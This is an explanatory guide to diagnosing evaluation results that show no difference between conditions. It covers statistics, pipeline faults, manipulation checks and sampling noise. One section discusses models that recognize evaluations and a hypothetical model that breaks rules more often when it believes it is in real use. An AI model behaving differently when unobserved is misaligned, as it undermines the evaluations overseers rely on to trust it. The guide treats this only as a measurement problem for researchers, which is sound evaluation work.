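# How to check an evaluation result that shows no difference between conditions

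## What can a result of no difference mean?

An evaluation of a language model is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the model's output. In many evaluations, researchers run the same questions under two conditions, meaning two versions of the set-up that differ in one respect, and compare the scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats such evaluations as experiments and criticizes the people who publish them for largely ignoring what other sciences know about analyzing experiments. Part of that knowledge concerns the null result, a comparison that shows no difference, or none that researchers can tell from chance.

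Suppose a team wants to know whether telling a model to mention risks and admit uncertainty makes its answers worse. The model answers 200 questions twice, once with this instruction and once without. A second language model judges each answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as a pass. For every question, the two answers either both pass or both fail. The obvious conclusion is that the instruction makes no difference to the quality of the answers.

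To analyze such data, the team would start with each item's paired difference, which is its score with the instruction minus its score without it. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, each paired difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the average of these differences is the difference between the two pass rates. Miller recommends using the paired differences instead of the two overall rates, because items that are hard under one condition tend to be hard under the other, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. By his formula, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference when the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

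A confidence interval and a p-value describe how far chance could account for the average. Dividing the variance of the paired differences by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error. The average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the conditions truly do not differ. *Experiments*, a set of Princeton lecture slides (Horta Ribeiro, 2026), gives the usual convention that researchers reject the assumption of no difference and call the result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or below.

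### Three results that researchers report in the same words

"We found no significant difference" could describe any row of the table below. The first row is the team's actual result, and the other two are results the same 200 items could have produced.

| Result | Items that pass only with the instruction | Items that pass only without it | Difference in pass rate | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
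|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every paired difference is zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 by the formula | undefined |
| The differences vary but cancel | 20 | 20 | 0 | −6.2 to +6.2 points | 1.0 |
| The average is not zero but is not significant | 14 | 26 | −6 points | −12.2 to +0.2 points | 0.06 |

If the differences cancel out, the verdicts on 40 items changed without changing the average. Those changes may be random variation, or the instruction may have improved some answers and made as many others worse. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found signs of both. She had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models had answered better on 500 prompts, with the answers held fixed. Rerunning the judge unchanged moved the overall score by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. When she rewrote the judge's criteria to put accuracy first, the share of prompts with changed outcomes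 was 6.7 percentage points higher than expected from unchanged reruns, while the overall score barely moved. The new criteria therefore had an effect that the overall score did not show.

In the bottom row, the team measured a loss of six points. The interval runs from a loss of about twelve points to a negligible gain, so the data are compatible with serious harm. Calling this "no difference" discards most of what the team learned. In *A Framework for Learning From Null Results*, Jacob, Doolittle and colleagues (2019) found the same confusion in trials of educational programs, where "null" could mean a precisely estimated zero, an estimate that missed significance, an effect too small to matter, an effect not worth its cost, or a mixture of findings across outcomes. They reserve the word for an estimate that is small in practical terms and has a tight confidence interval. By that standard,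 the bottom row is an imprecise estimate, not a null result.

The team's own result, which looks like the cleanest of the three, cannot be tested in the usual way. The paired differences don't vary, so the standard error is zero, the interval has no width, and the test statistic is zero divided by zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the paired variance can fall to zero when two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. That zero describes only the sample, and two hundred items cannot determine a pass rate exactly, even when the interval has zero width.

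### When every pair is identical

Language models normally produce text by sampling. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which in principle makes the output repeatable. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still return varying outputs at that setting. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites the lab's count of 80 different completions in 1,000 runs.

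Judges' verdicts also vary between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a pilot in which one judge compared two models' answers to each of 50 prompts ten times, at temperature zero and with identical inputs. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the prompts, and the average rate of disagreement between runs was 6.4%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges' repeated verdicts at temperature 1 agreed about 86% of the time.

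Let q be the chance that an item's verdict differs between two runs through random variation alone. If items vary independently, the chance that all 200 pairs match is (1 − q)²⁰⁰. With q at 6.4%, the team should expect about 13 mismatched pairs, and the chance of none is around two in a million. With q at 1%, the chance of none is 13%, and with q at 0.1% it is 82%. The 6.4% comes from a judge choosing between two answers, so it will not apply exactly to pass or fail verdicts on single answers. But the team also generated fresh answers for each condition, which adds variation that the pilot did not have. Unless the team has reason to believe that q is tiny, it should respond to 200 matches out of 200 by looking for a fault, such as a script that scored the same file of answers twice.

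Sometimes q really is tiny and nothing in the software is broken. The task may be deterministic, as when a model copies a date out of a document and a program checks the match. Or the items may all be far too easy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift between runs and found the effect negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that is almost certain of every answer will pass every time. The team has still learned little, because an instruction can't raise scores on items that always pass, and the items may be too easy for it to lower them.

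Temperature zero is a weaker explanation for finding no difference than it seems. Even perfectly repeatable software only guarantees the same output for the same input, and here the inputs differ by an instruction. The wording of at least some answers should change, even if no verdict does. Reading a dozen pairs of answers side by side takes a few minutes and will often narrow down the possible causes.

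### From the condition to the score

Five things must happen for the instruction's effect to show up in the team's results. The instruction must reach the model, and it must change the answer. The judge must be able to see the change, the scale must record it, and the recorded change must be large enough to stand out from random variation. If any one of them doesn't happen, the team can get the same result of no difference.

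An experimental condition can fail to reach the model without any warning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports such a case. The researchers wanted answers from a model that reasons in writing before it replies, but the chat template, the software that formats the prompt for the model, switched reasoning off by default. Four graphics processors spent four hours generating answers without reasoning, which were saved under a filename for the reasoning condition. Nothing crashed, and the numbers were consistent with one another. The researchers noticed only because a fresh baseline gave 1.1% on a measure where their stored figure was 24%. If the default had applied to both sides of a comparison between reasoning and no reasoning, both would have run without reasoning. The failure can also be partial, as in Horta Ribeiro's hypothetical example of a system that rewrites users'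 prompts and drops the experimental instruction from some of them.

A model can also receive an instruction and give the same answers it would have given without it. This is the only case in which it is accurate to say "the instruction made no difference", and even then the reason matters. *More than meets the ITT* (Kane, 2024), a guide to non-significant results in survey experiments, discusses respondents who have already had the treatment in ordinary life. Telling people at the height of the pandemic that the coronavirus was dangerous might have had no effect in an experiment, because everyone had already heard it. Similarly, a cautionary instruction might not change the answers of a model already trained to mention risks. The team's finding would hold for that model but would be weak evidence about the effect of cautionary instructions on other models.

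If the answers do get worse, the judge may still miss it. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) separates whether a judge shows a preference between two identical answers from whether it picks the better answer when there is one. In the paper's main study, on 102 items from a benchmark called RewardBench 2, the judging set-up passed the test on identical answers but fell short on the pairs that differed. A judge like that would give the team stable verdicts even if quality had fallen.

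A pass/fail scale can hide a change that the judge detected. If an answer drops from 5 to 4 and still passes, the paired difference in verdicts is zero. EGAP's *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, describes a similar problem with a program to improve school attendance, where the schools define "on time" so generously that almost every pupil counts as punctual.

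Most real breaks are partial, and their effects multiply. Suppose the instruction spoils 20% of answers when it reaches the prompt, but it reaches only 60% of prompts. Then 12% of answers get worse. If the judge lowers the score for half of those, 6% of answers score lower, and if half of the lowered scores cross the pass mark, the pass rate changes by 3%, or six items in 200. The standard error in the lower two rows of the table was about three points, so an effect of this size would be hard to distinguish from noise. Kane observes that the faults he lists tend to pull estimates toward zero, which is how a sizable effect can produce a null result even when no single stage has failed completely.

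### Absence of evidence

Statisticians have written most about the last stage, random variation. The standard reference is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a one-page note in the *BMJ* by two medical statisticians. They wrote that doctors call a trial "negative" when its p-value exceeds 0.05, as though it had shown that the treatments do not differ, when usually it has only failed to show that they do. Most trials were too small to tell. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, but a calculation had called for 1,800. It had a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference the researchers cared about was real. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed the cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

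In their other case, the mistake made doctors slow to recognize the value of a treatment. Of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, only five had shown a statistically significant effect. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

If a study would very probably have detected an effect and did not, that is evidence against the effect, so "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" goes too far if taken literally. EGAP's guide rightly urges researchers to publish precise null results. Altman and Bland's point is that a p-value above 0.05 does not show whether the study was likely to detect the effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues note in *Replication of null results* that a study with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, will still miss that effect one time in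 five. They also reanalyzed 15 null results from a large project to replicate cancer research. The project had counted 11 as successfully replicated because neither the original nor the repeat was significant. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data place the effect close to zero, supported only four, even with a generous definition of "close".

Some recent language-model studies are careful about how they interpret a result of no difference. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which tests how models make decisions, found an effect in GPT-4o and none in Claude, and labels the Claude results "inconclusive nulls". *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) rules out two faults in its measurements but acknowledges that it had no positive control, a case with a known effect, so it cannot say how large an effect it would have detected.

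That admission concerns a problem that a bigger study would not have fixed. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items halve it but leave the other four stages unchanged. Pooling the trials revealed streptokinase's effect because the patients had received the drug and the researchers could count the deaths. If the team's instruction never reached the model, 20,000 questions would narrow the interval around zero enough to meet the strict definition of a null result that Jacob and colleagues propose, but the team would still know nothing about the instruction's effect. With the partial breaks described above, more questions would bring the estimate closer to a loss of 3 points, even though the instruction spoils 20% of the answers it reaches.

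## Did the model receive two different conditions?

The team should first check whether the model received two different inputs. The team's record of the prompts is not enough to confirm this, because several programs process a prompt after the team writes it. One script inserts the question and the instruction into a template. The chat template adds markers that separate instructions from questions, a tokenizer turns the text into tokens, and a server feeds the tokens to the model. Other scripts then save the answer, send it to the judge and read the judge's score. A fault at any of these steps can make the two conditions look identical without producing an error message.

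### Faults that make the conditions identical

Suppose the template has a field named "instruction" and the script fills one named "instructions". The prompts in both conditions will then have an empty field, or the field's name as literal text, where the instruction should be. The model will probably answer the question anyway, and the answers will look normal. A stray placeholder is easier to notice when it spoils the answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a placeholder in the answer format of CyberMetric, a cybersecurity benchmark, that disrupted four of ten models. Two returned mostly empty outputs, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid responses once the researchers removed the placeholder.

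When a prompt exceeds the model's limit, some servers drop the end of it without warning, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). If the team had placed its instruction after a long document, the model could have received the document without the instruction, even though the team's log showed the complete prompt. This would affect only the longest items, so checking a few short ones would not reveal it.

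Systems that call a model several times can lose text in more places. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that organize a series of calls to a model. In one scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the answers. The multiple-choice options reached only 0–4% of the calls that answered the parts. Gringras also tried a scaffold called RLM, but the benchmark's restrictive system prompt stopped it from working as a scaffold in all ten test cases. Anyone comparing results with and without RLM could have found no difference for that reason alone.

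If the team is comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, the prompts should be identical, so the team should look for a fault in the weights. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small set of weights that the software adds to the original model. If the software ignores the adapter, the original model answers in both conditions. Resolve AI, a company that builds software agents for engineers, reported a partial failure with its own fine-tuned model. The model wrote plausible text but scored lower than expected, and its token probabilities were almost the same as the original model's.

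To find the cause, the engineers trained a model until it had memorized a small dataset, then measured its loss on the same data. Loss is the average of −log(probability) over the correct tokens. It was about 0.0001 during training and about 0.03 after they saved and reloaded the model. This corresponds to a drop from 99.99% to roughly 97% probability per token, which nobody would have noticed from reading the model's output. Training had divided the adapter among several processors, and the software had saved only one processor's share.

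A provider can also run the wrong model. Gringras discarded 2,000 records because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them instead of Gemini 3 Pro. If a team had compared those two versions through the same route, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have run in both conditions. Gringras discarded another 66 records because the stored prompt belonged to a different item.

The remaining faults concern stored answers. Evaluation scripts often save the answers they have collected so that an interrupted run can resume. If a script looks them up by question number alone, it will reuse the first condition's answers for the second condition without running the model again. (The prompt caching offered by commercial services doesn't cause this fault, because it reuses computation on repeated text but still generates a new answer.) The scoring script may also open the same file twice, even though the model answered properly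 under both conditions. Either fault would produce the team's 200 matching verdicts, provided the judge gives identical answers the same verdict.

### Checking what went in and what came out

Each fault leaves a different trace, so the team can often identify it by comparing the two conditions at several points.

| Fault | Input to the model | Answers | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty template field | Same in both conditions | Differ only by chance | Compare the final token sequences |
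| Truncated prompt | Same on long items | Differ only by chance on those items | Compare the server's token count with the team's own |
| Adapter that does not load | Same, as intended | Differ only by chance | Compare token probabilities with the original model's |
| Cached answers | None in the second condition | One set, used twice | Search for identical texts |
| One file scored twice | Different | Different | Compare the texts that the judge received |
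| Default score for an unreadable reply | Different | Different | Count parse failures by condition |

The most direct check is to compare the final token sequences from the two conditions for every item. They should differ only by the instruction's tokens, so the comparison also exposes unintended differences. Commercial services rarely show these sequences, but they usually report how many tokens each prompt contained. If the instruction is 25 tokens long, the count for every item should be about 25 higher in the condition that includes it.

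A program can easily compare the output texts from the two conditions. When the model samples at random, two separately generated answers of several hundred words will seldom match exactly, so even a few exact matches deserve an explanation. Different wording does not prove that the instruction reached the model, because random sampling alone produces different wording.

Token probabilities avoid that problem. The team takes one fixed answer, supplies it to the model under each condition, and records the probability of each token in it. For an answer of T tokens, the average change is

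D = (1/T) × Σ |log p₁(t) − log p₀(t)|

where p₁(t) is the probability of token t with the instruction and p₀(t) its probability without. If D is no larger than when the team runs one condition twice, the model is probably receiving the same input. The repeat is necessary because, as the work on reproducibility described earlier found, token probabilities shift a little between runs anyway. The same calculation works for an adapter, with the fine-tuned model supplying p₁ and the original model p₀. Some services do not report probabilities for supplied text, and there the team has to rely on token counts and on reading.

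All these checks should happen as close as possible to the text the model actually reads. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) describes his own company's test system, in which one model plays a text adventure and another narrates it. The player has a limited budget of moves, and the experiment varied how the narrator described it. Before the launch, Bronder confirmed that all 48 budget events in a trial run carried the correct value. That check didn't cover the prose the narrator wrote from those values, which is what the player read. In the conditions that presented the budget as a fading lantern, 396 of 4,011 passages about it (9.9%) contradicted the true value, nearly always by making the budget sound smaller.

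### When a missing score becomes a number

After the judge replies, a script has to parse the reply to find the score. Scripts often record a default, such as 0, when they find no score. The default hides the failure and can cancel a real difference. Suppose 180 of the team's answers deserve to pass without the instruction and 168 with it. If the script cannot read the judge's replies for 12 of the 180 and records those answers as fails, both conditions show 168 passes. If it can read none of the 400 replies, every answer gets the same score and all 200 pairs match.

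If the same share m of replies is unreadable in both conditions, and good and bad answers are equally likely to be unreadable, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − m) times its true size. With 10% of replies unreadable, a loss of six points would appear as 5.4. Unequal shares are more dangerous because they can hide a difference, reverse it or create one.

*Madison ORPO v4 Eval Analysis* (2026), one developer's account of a personal project, describes a default of this kind. The developer fine-tuned a model to write like James Madison and had another model score 36 replies from 0 to 10. In four cases the judge scored every component but left out the overall score, and the script recorded 0.0. Replacing those zeros with the averages of the component scores raised the model's average from 7.69 to 8.52. The same fault had lowered the previous version's average from 4.10 to 3.41, so the gap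 between the versions hardly changed, but nothing in the script guaranteed that the fault would affect both about equally.

Gringras's results show how much a comparison can depend on the way failures are counted. He calculated safety rates on multiple-choice questions twice, counting unreadable answers as unsafe and then leaving them out. DeepSeek V3.2 gave more unreadable answers without the question-splitting scaffold (3.2%) than with it (1.1%), and counting them as unsafe reduced the scaffold's apparent harm from 25.0 percentage points to 23.1. Gemini 3 Pro's result under a different scaffold went from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.6.

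Leaving out answers that a script cannot read can bias the result, since they may be worse than the rest. If the judge's reply is unreadable, the team can ask the same judge again. Gringras did this, and only five answers were left without a score. If the model's own answer is unreadable, it makes sense to report the number of failures in each condition and show the result with and without them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) similarly uses three analyses. The main one counts attempts that ended in an error as incorrect, the second leaves out attempts affected by a known software bug, and the third keeps only questions for which every set-up completed at least one attempt. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports missing answers and copied placeholders separately from accuracy, since accuracy alone would not distinguish them from other wrong answers.

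A parser can misread a reply without reporting a failure, so counting failures will not reveal this kind of error. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras used a script that looked for a single capital letter as the answer and accepted the word "I" at the start of a sentence. The bug penalized a framework that tended to write long replies, compared with one that tended to answer in single letters. The gap between them was 48 percentage points before he fixed the bug and 15 points afterward. Bronder found a similar error in his game, where a model translated the player's messages into commands. The player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the system logged that the player had halted and declared its quest complete. Of 256 recorded halts, 11 were not clearly the player's own decision, and none of them came from the control condition.

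Both men found these errors by reading the raw text. Reading also showed Gringras that the script for a side test, a bias benchmark, had left the answer options out of the prompts. No model had ever chosen the answer "unknown", which had looked like evidence of severe bias. He had run hundreds of alternative statistical analyses on his main data, and he notes that such analyses did not detect the parser bug.

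The number of pairs the team should read depends on how rare a fault it wants to detect. If a fault affects a share f of items, a random sample of n pairs will include at least one affected pair with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Thirty pairs give a 96% chance of including a fault that affects 10% of items, but only a 26% chance for one that affects 1%. The sample should be random and include the full prompt, the answer, the judge's reply and the recorded score. To find rarer faults, the team needs to run automated comparisons on all 200 items.

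### Did the instruction change the answers?

If the verdicts match across conditions, the model may have ignored the instruction or never received it, and the verdicts alone don't show which. Survey experiments have the same problem, because some respondents don't read what they are shown and others read it but aren't influenced by it. Kane cites estimates that often put the share of inattentive respondents at 15% to 40%.

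Survey researchers test for this with manipulation checks. A factual check asks about the content that differed between conditions and has one correct answer. A classic check measures whatever the researchers were trying to change. In Kane's example, researchers want to learn whether believing that a military draft is likely affects support for war, so they try to create that belief in one group. The check asks how likely people think a draft is. If the two groups give similar answers, the experiment has not yet tested the theory about support for war. Kane notes that well under half of published experiments in political science include such a check.

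The team could run both kinds of check. For the factual check, it could ask the model, in a separate copy of each conversation, what instructions it had received. For the classic check, it could count the answers that mention a risk or admit uncertainty. A count of 150 with the instruction and 40 without would show that the instruction had changed the answers. Counts of 45 and 40 would suggest that the model had largely ignored it, but Kane lists other explanations for a failed check. The check may be a poor measure, or the treatment may be too weak, such as a single changed sentence in several paragraphs. If the model already adds warnings to everything, both counts will be high.

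Kane advises against dropping cases based on any check that comes after the treatment, because this undermines random assignment. Dropping the items on which the instruction had no visible effect would cause a related problem in the team's paired design. The instruction may add warnings to medical answers and leave arithmetic answers unchanged, in which case the remaining items would no longer represent the original 200.

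Checks also contain errors. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, re-examine an experiment that gave people ten tips for spotting false news and then asked three comprehension questions. About 82% answered each question correctly at the first attempt, but only 66% answered all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had absorbed the tips, because someone can understand the advice and still answer a question wrong. Their method uses three checks whose errors are unrelated to one another to estimate the effect among people who took in the treatment. The team's main result should keep all 200 items.

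### A prompt that the model does not believe

Some conditions require the model to accept a claim, as well as receive and understand it. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model behaves worse when nobody is testing it. One prompt tells the model that it is in real use, and the other tells it that it is in a test. If the model treats both as tests, perhaps because the tasks look artificial, both conditions measure its behavior under test. The researchers will find no difference even if the model would behave differently in real use. A factual check would not reveal this problem, because the model could accurately repeat the claim without acting on it.

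If the model only partly disbelieves the prompt, the effect is the same but weaker. For example, a model might break a rule in 30% of the cases it treats as real and 10% of those it treats as tests. If the prompt about real use raises the share of cases it treats as real from 5% to 15%, the overall rate of rule-breaking rises from 11% to 13%, so the evaluation shows a difference of 2 points when the true difference is 20.

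There is some evidence for this concern. Bronder cites work by Needham and colleagues (2025) that found models could recognize evaluations at better than chance. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) measured behavior instead. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tasks worded either like an evaluation or like a casual request from a user. In a code repair task, they checked whether the model put its code in the required block separately from whether the code worked. The evaluation wording made the model more likely to format its reply correctly but did not improve the repairs, so anyone who scored only the repairs would have missed the effect. The experiment shows that the wording mattered for this model, but it does not establish whether the model thought it was being evaluated. An ordinary response to formal wording could also explain the result.

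Researchers can check the model's belief more directly by asking it after each task whether it thought it was being tested, or by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Asking before the task might plant the suspicion. Nakamura and Imai warn of a similar problem in surveys, where early attention checks can influence later answers. Neither method is fully reliable, since a model may not mention a suspicion that affects its behavior. But if most replies under the "real use" prompt describe the task as a test, researchers have good reason not to treat equal behavior as evidence that testing makes no difference.

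A passed manipulation check does not show that the outcome was measured well, which is why Kane treats poor measurement of the outcome as a separate explanation for null results. Suppose the team finds warnings in 150 answers written with the instruction and 40 written without it, while all 200 pairs of verdicts still match. The team can then rule out that the instruction never reached the model, but it cannot yet conclude that the answers are equally good, because counting warnings does not test whether the judge would have noticed a worse answer.

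## Could the sampling settings explain the result?

An instruction can reach the model and change what it is likely to write, yet leave the answers looking the same. The instruction changes the model's scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, which software converts into probabilities before picking a token. The text changes only if the sampling settings allow the new probabilities to lead to a different token, and the team will see the difference only if it collects enough answers.

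Temperature enters at the conversion:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they have 69% and 31%, and at T = 0.1 about 98% and 2%. At zero the formula breaks down, and the software takes the token with the highest logit, a method known as greedy decoding.

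At temperatures above zero, the software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed, prompt and software should give the same draws. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls fixing the seed to reduce noise brittle, because it works only on exactly the same model. It wouldn't remove much noise from the team's comparison either, since the instruction changes the probabilities and the two answers diverge after the first token that differs. Fixing the seed can also hide variation, because if a script sends the same seed with every request, twenty samples may be twenty copies of one answer, and the item will look perfectly stable.

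### What greedy decoding hides

Suppose an item asks whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the first word of the model's reply determines its answer. Without the instruction, the model gives "No" a probability of 90% and "Yes" 10%. With it, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. Greedy decoding returns "No" both times, but someone using the model at temperature 1 would get the wrong answer, "Yes", four times as often. A small change can also reverse the greedy answer, as when the probability of "No" falls from 51% to 49%.

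A null result at temperature zero may not hold at the temperature people use. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each configuration. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, a difference well within the noise.

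Outputs can vary even at temperature zero because adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that the main cause of varying output is the load on the server, which determines the batch size. In its 1,000 runs of one prompt about Richard Feynman, the first 102 tokens always matched, but then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used routines that keep the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software with such routines, which runs about 34% slower on average. The software also accepts a seed for each request, so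 answers sampled at higher temperatures can be reproduced too.

Rounding changes the greedy choice only when the top two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-token choices by a small model when it processed each text alone and in batches of 32. The choice changed 62 times, always where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which makes the first token at most about 5% more likely than the second. In the drug example, the instruction narrows the gap from 2.2 to 0.4, which is still much wider than that. Greedy decoding can therefore let meaningless rounding differences change the output while hiding a large effect of the instruction.

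### What one answer per item can reveal

Sampling at a normal temperature allows such shifts to affect the results, but a single sample provides little information about an item. Suppose the instruction raises an item's chance of passing from 40% to 55%. With one answer per condition, the item goes from fail to pass with probability 0.60 × 0.55 = 33%, goes from pass to fail with probability 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, and gets the same verdict in both conditions the remaining 49% of the time. If the chance had stayed at 40%, the verdicts would match 52% of the time, so one pair of answers is not enough to tell whether the instruction had an effect.

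If all 200 items improved in this way, the average would reveal it. The pass rate would rise by 15 points, about three standard errors. The difficulty arises when the team wants to know about particular items, or when different items move in different directions. Twenty answers per condition would give about 8 passes and 11 passes on this item, a difference of 15 points with a standard error of 16. An 80% chance of detecting the change on this item alone would take about 170 answers per condition. Few teams can afford that for every item, but they can learn a lot from a handful of samples per item by analyzing all the items together. (Extra samples also reduce the smallest average effect that the evaluation can detect, which is a separate calculation.)

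### Running one condition twice

Before the team interprets 200 matching verdicts, it needs to know how many would match if nothing had changed. It can find out with a same-condition repeat, which means running the condition without the instruction a second time, with caching switched off, and comparing the two sets of verdicts. The table assumes 13 mismatches, based on the 6.4% disagreement rate in the earlier pilot.

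| Verdicts that differ in the same-condition repeat | Verdicts that differ between conditions | What the team should suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Stable output, very easy items, or stored answers in both comparisons |
| 13 | 0 | One set of answers used for both conditions |
| 13 | 14 | No effect on the verdicts, or one too small to see this way |
| 13 | 40 | A real effect, which may cancel out in the average |

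The second row is the most informative for the team's result. Two different conditions should not agree with each other more closely than one condition agrees with itself.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call their version of this check an identity control. They ran every text alone twice before running it in a batch. No choice changed between the first two runs, so they could attribute the 62 changes to batching. The noise also depended on text length and batch size, which few people would think to record. For one model, batch size made no difference to texts of 512 tokens. Texts of 384 tokens were unaffected in batches of 32, but in batches of 8 or 16 the gap between the top two logits shifted at more than half of the steps. The team should therefore repeat its own items on its own service rather than rely on a published noise figure.

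In Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 attempts, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not consistently reduce this noise. Small differences start early in a run and grow. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same 93 tokens and then began its next sentence with either "Let me search" or "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

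A stable total can hide changes in individual results between runs, as it did when Yorke reran her judge. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent whose overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in eight agents that optimize programs. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while an agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

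Some systems give much more consistent results. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. On 48 of them, the partial-credit score was the same in every run. The model fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, six in none, and two in four of the five. On average, two runs differed on 1.6% of the tasks. Even at that rate, the chance that 200 independent pairs would all match is about 4%.

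Scores can also stay steady because the scoring program gives the same mark to different courses of action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes repeats that got nearly the same score for this reason. They showed that the scorer was stable, but not that the agent behaved the same way each time. Unexpectedly steady results may also point to a wrong setting. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that the answers of Llama models in one data source varied less than expected, and suggests faulty settings as the likely cause.

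### Effects that cancel

Suppose the instruction raises the chance of passing from 35% to 65% on half of the 200 items and lowers it from 65% to 35% on the other half. The average chance is 50% in both conditions, so the overall pass rate doesn't show either effect.

This would be hard to detect with only one answer per item. On average, 109 verdicts would differ between the two conditions, compared with 91 between two runs of the same condition. The difference of 18 is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it.

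With 20 answers per item and condition, the team can calculate each item's pass rate under both conditions and subtract one from the other. The true changes of +0.30 and −0.30 contribute 0.30² = 0.09 to the variance of these differences. Random variation contributes p(1 − p)/20 for each condition, or 2 × 0.35 × 0.65/20 ≈ 0.023 in all, which brings the total to about 0.11. If every item had stayed at 50%, the variance would be 2 × 0.50 × 0.50/20 = 0.025. With 200 items, chance moves an estimate of that 0.025 by only about 0.0025, so the team could not mistake one case for the other.

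In practice the team does not know the true probabilities, but it can estimate the random part from the answers and subtract it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the formula, which for pass or fail verdicts becomes

V = Var(d) − average of [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (K − 1)

Here d is an item's difference in pass rate, p₀ and p₁ are its observed pass rates without and with the instruction, and K is the number of answers per condition. V estimates how much the true effects vary between items. In the example, V is about 0.09, and its square root matches the typical deviation from the average effect, 30 points.

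The subtraction matters because the random part does not shrink when the team adds items. In the paper's test with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, omitting the subtraction gave errors of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. Five answers per condition would still be enough for the team's example, where the expected variance would be about 0.18, compared with 0.10 if every item had stayed at 50%. Smaller changes need more answers, more items, or both, because changes of 10 points in each direction add only 0.01 to the variance.

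If V is clearly above zero, the next step is to find out which items changed. For instance, the instruction might improve medical answers and worsen arithmetic answers. Some of the items with the largest differences will have changed by chance, so the team should test any pattern on fresh answers. V can also be large when the average effect is not zero, and in that case too the instruction's effect depends on the item.

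### Keeping everything else the same

A change that affects only one condition is harder to handle than noise. Suppose the team collects all the answers without the instruction on Monday and all those with it on Thursday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday. A four-point gain from the update could cancel a four-point loss from the instruction. Collecting more answers on the same days would not help, and repeating Monday's run later that day would not reveal the problem.

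The team can fix this by interleaving the runs, either putting all 400 requests in random order or sending both versions of an item one after the other and randomizing which goes first. An update or a busy period on the server will then affect both conditions about equally. The team should also store with every answer the date and the model version the service reports. Even without an announced update, commercial services can be less consistent than a model on the team's own machines. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time when researchers repeated the same prompt at temperature zero, compared with less than a tenth for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper cites research that traces some of the extra variability in commercial services to optimizations users cannot see.

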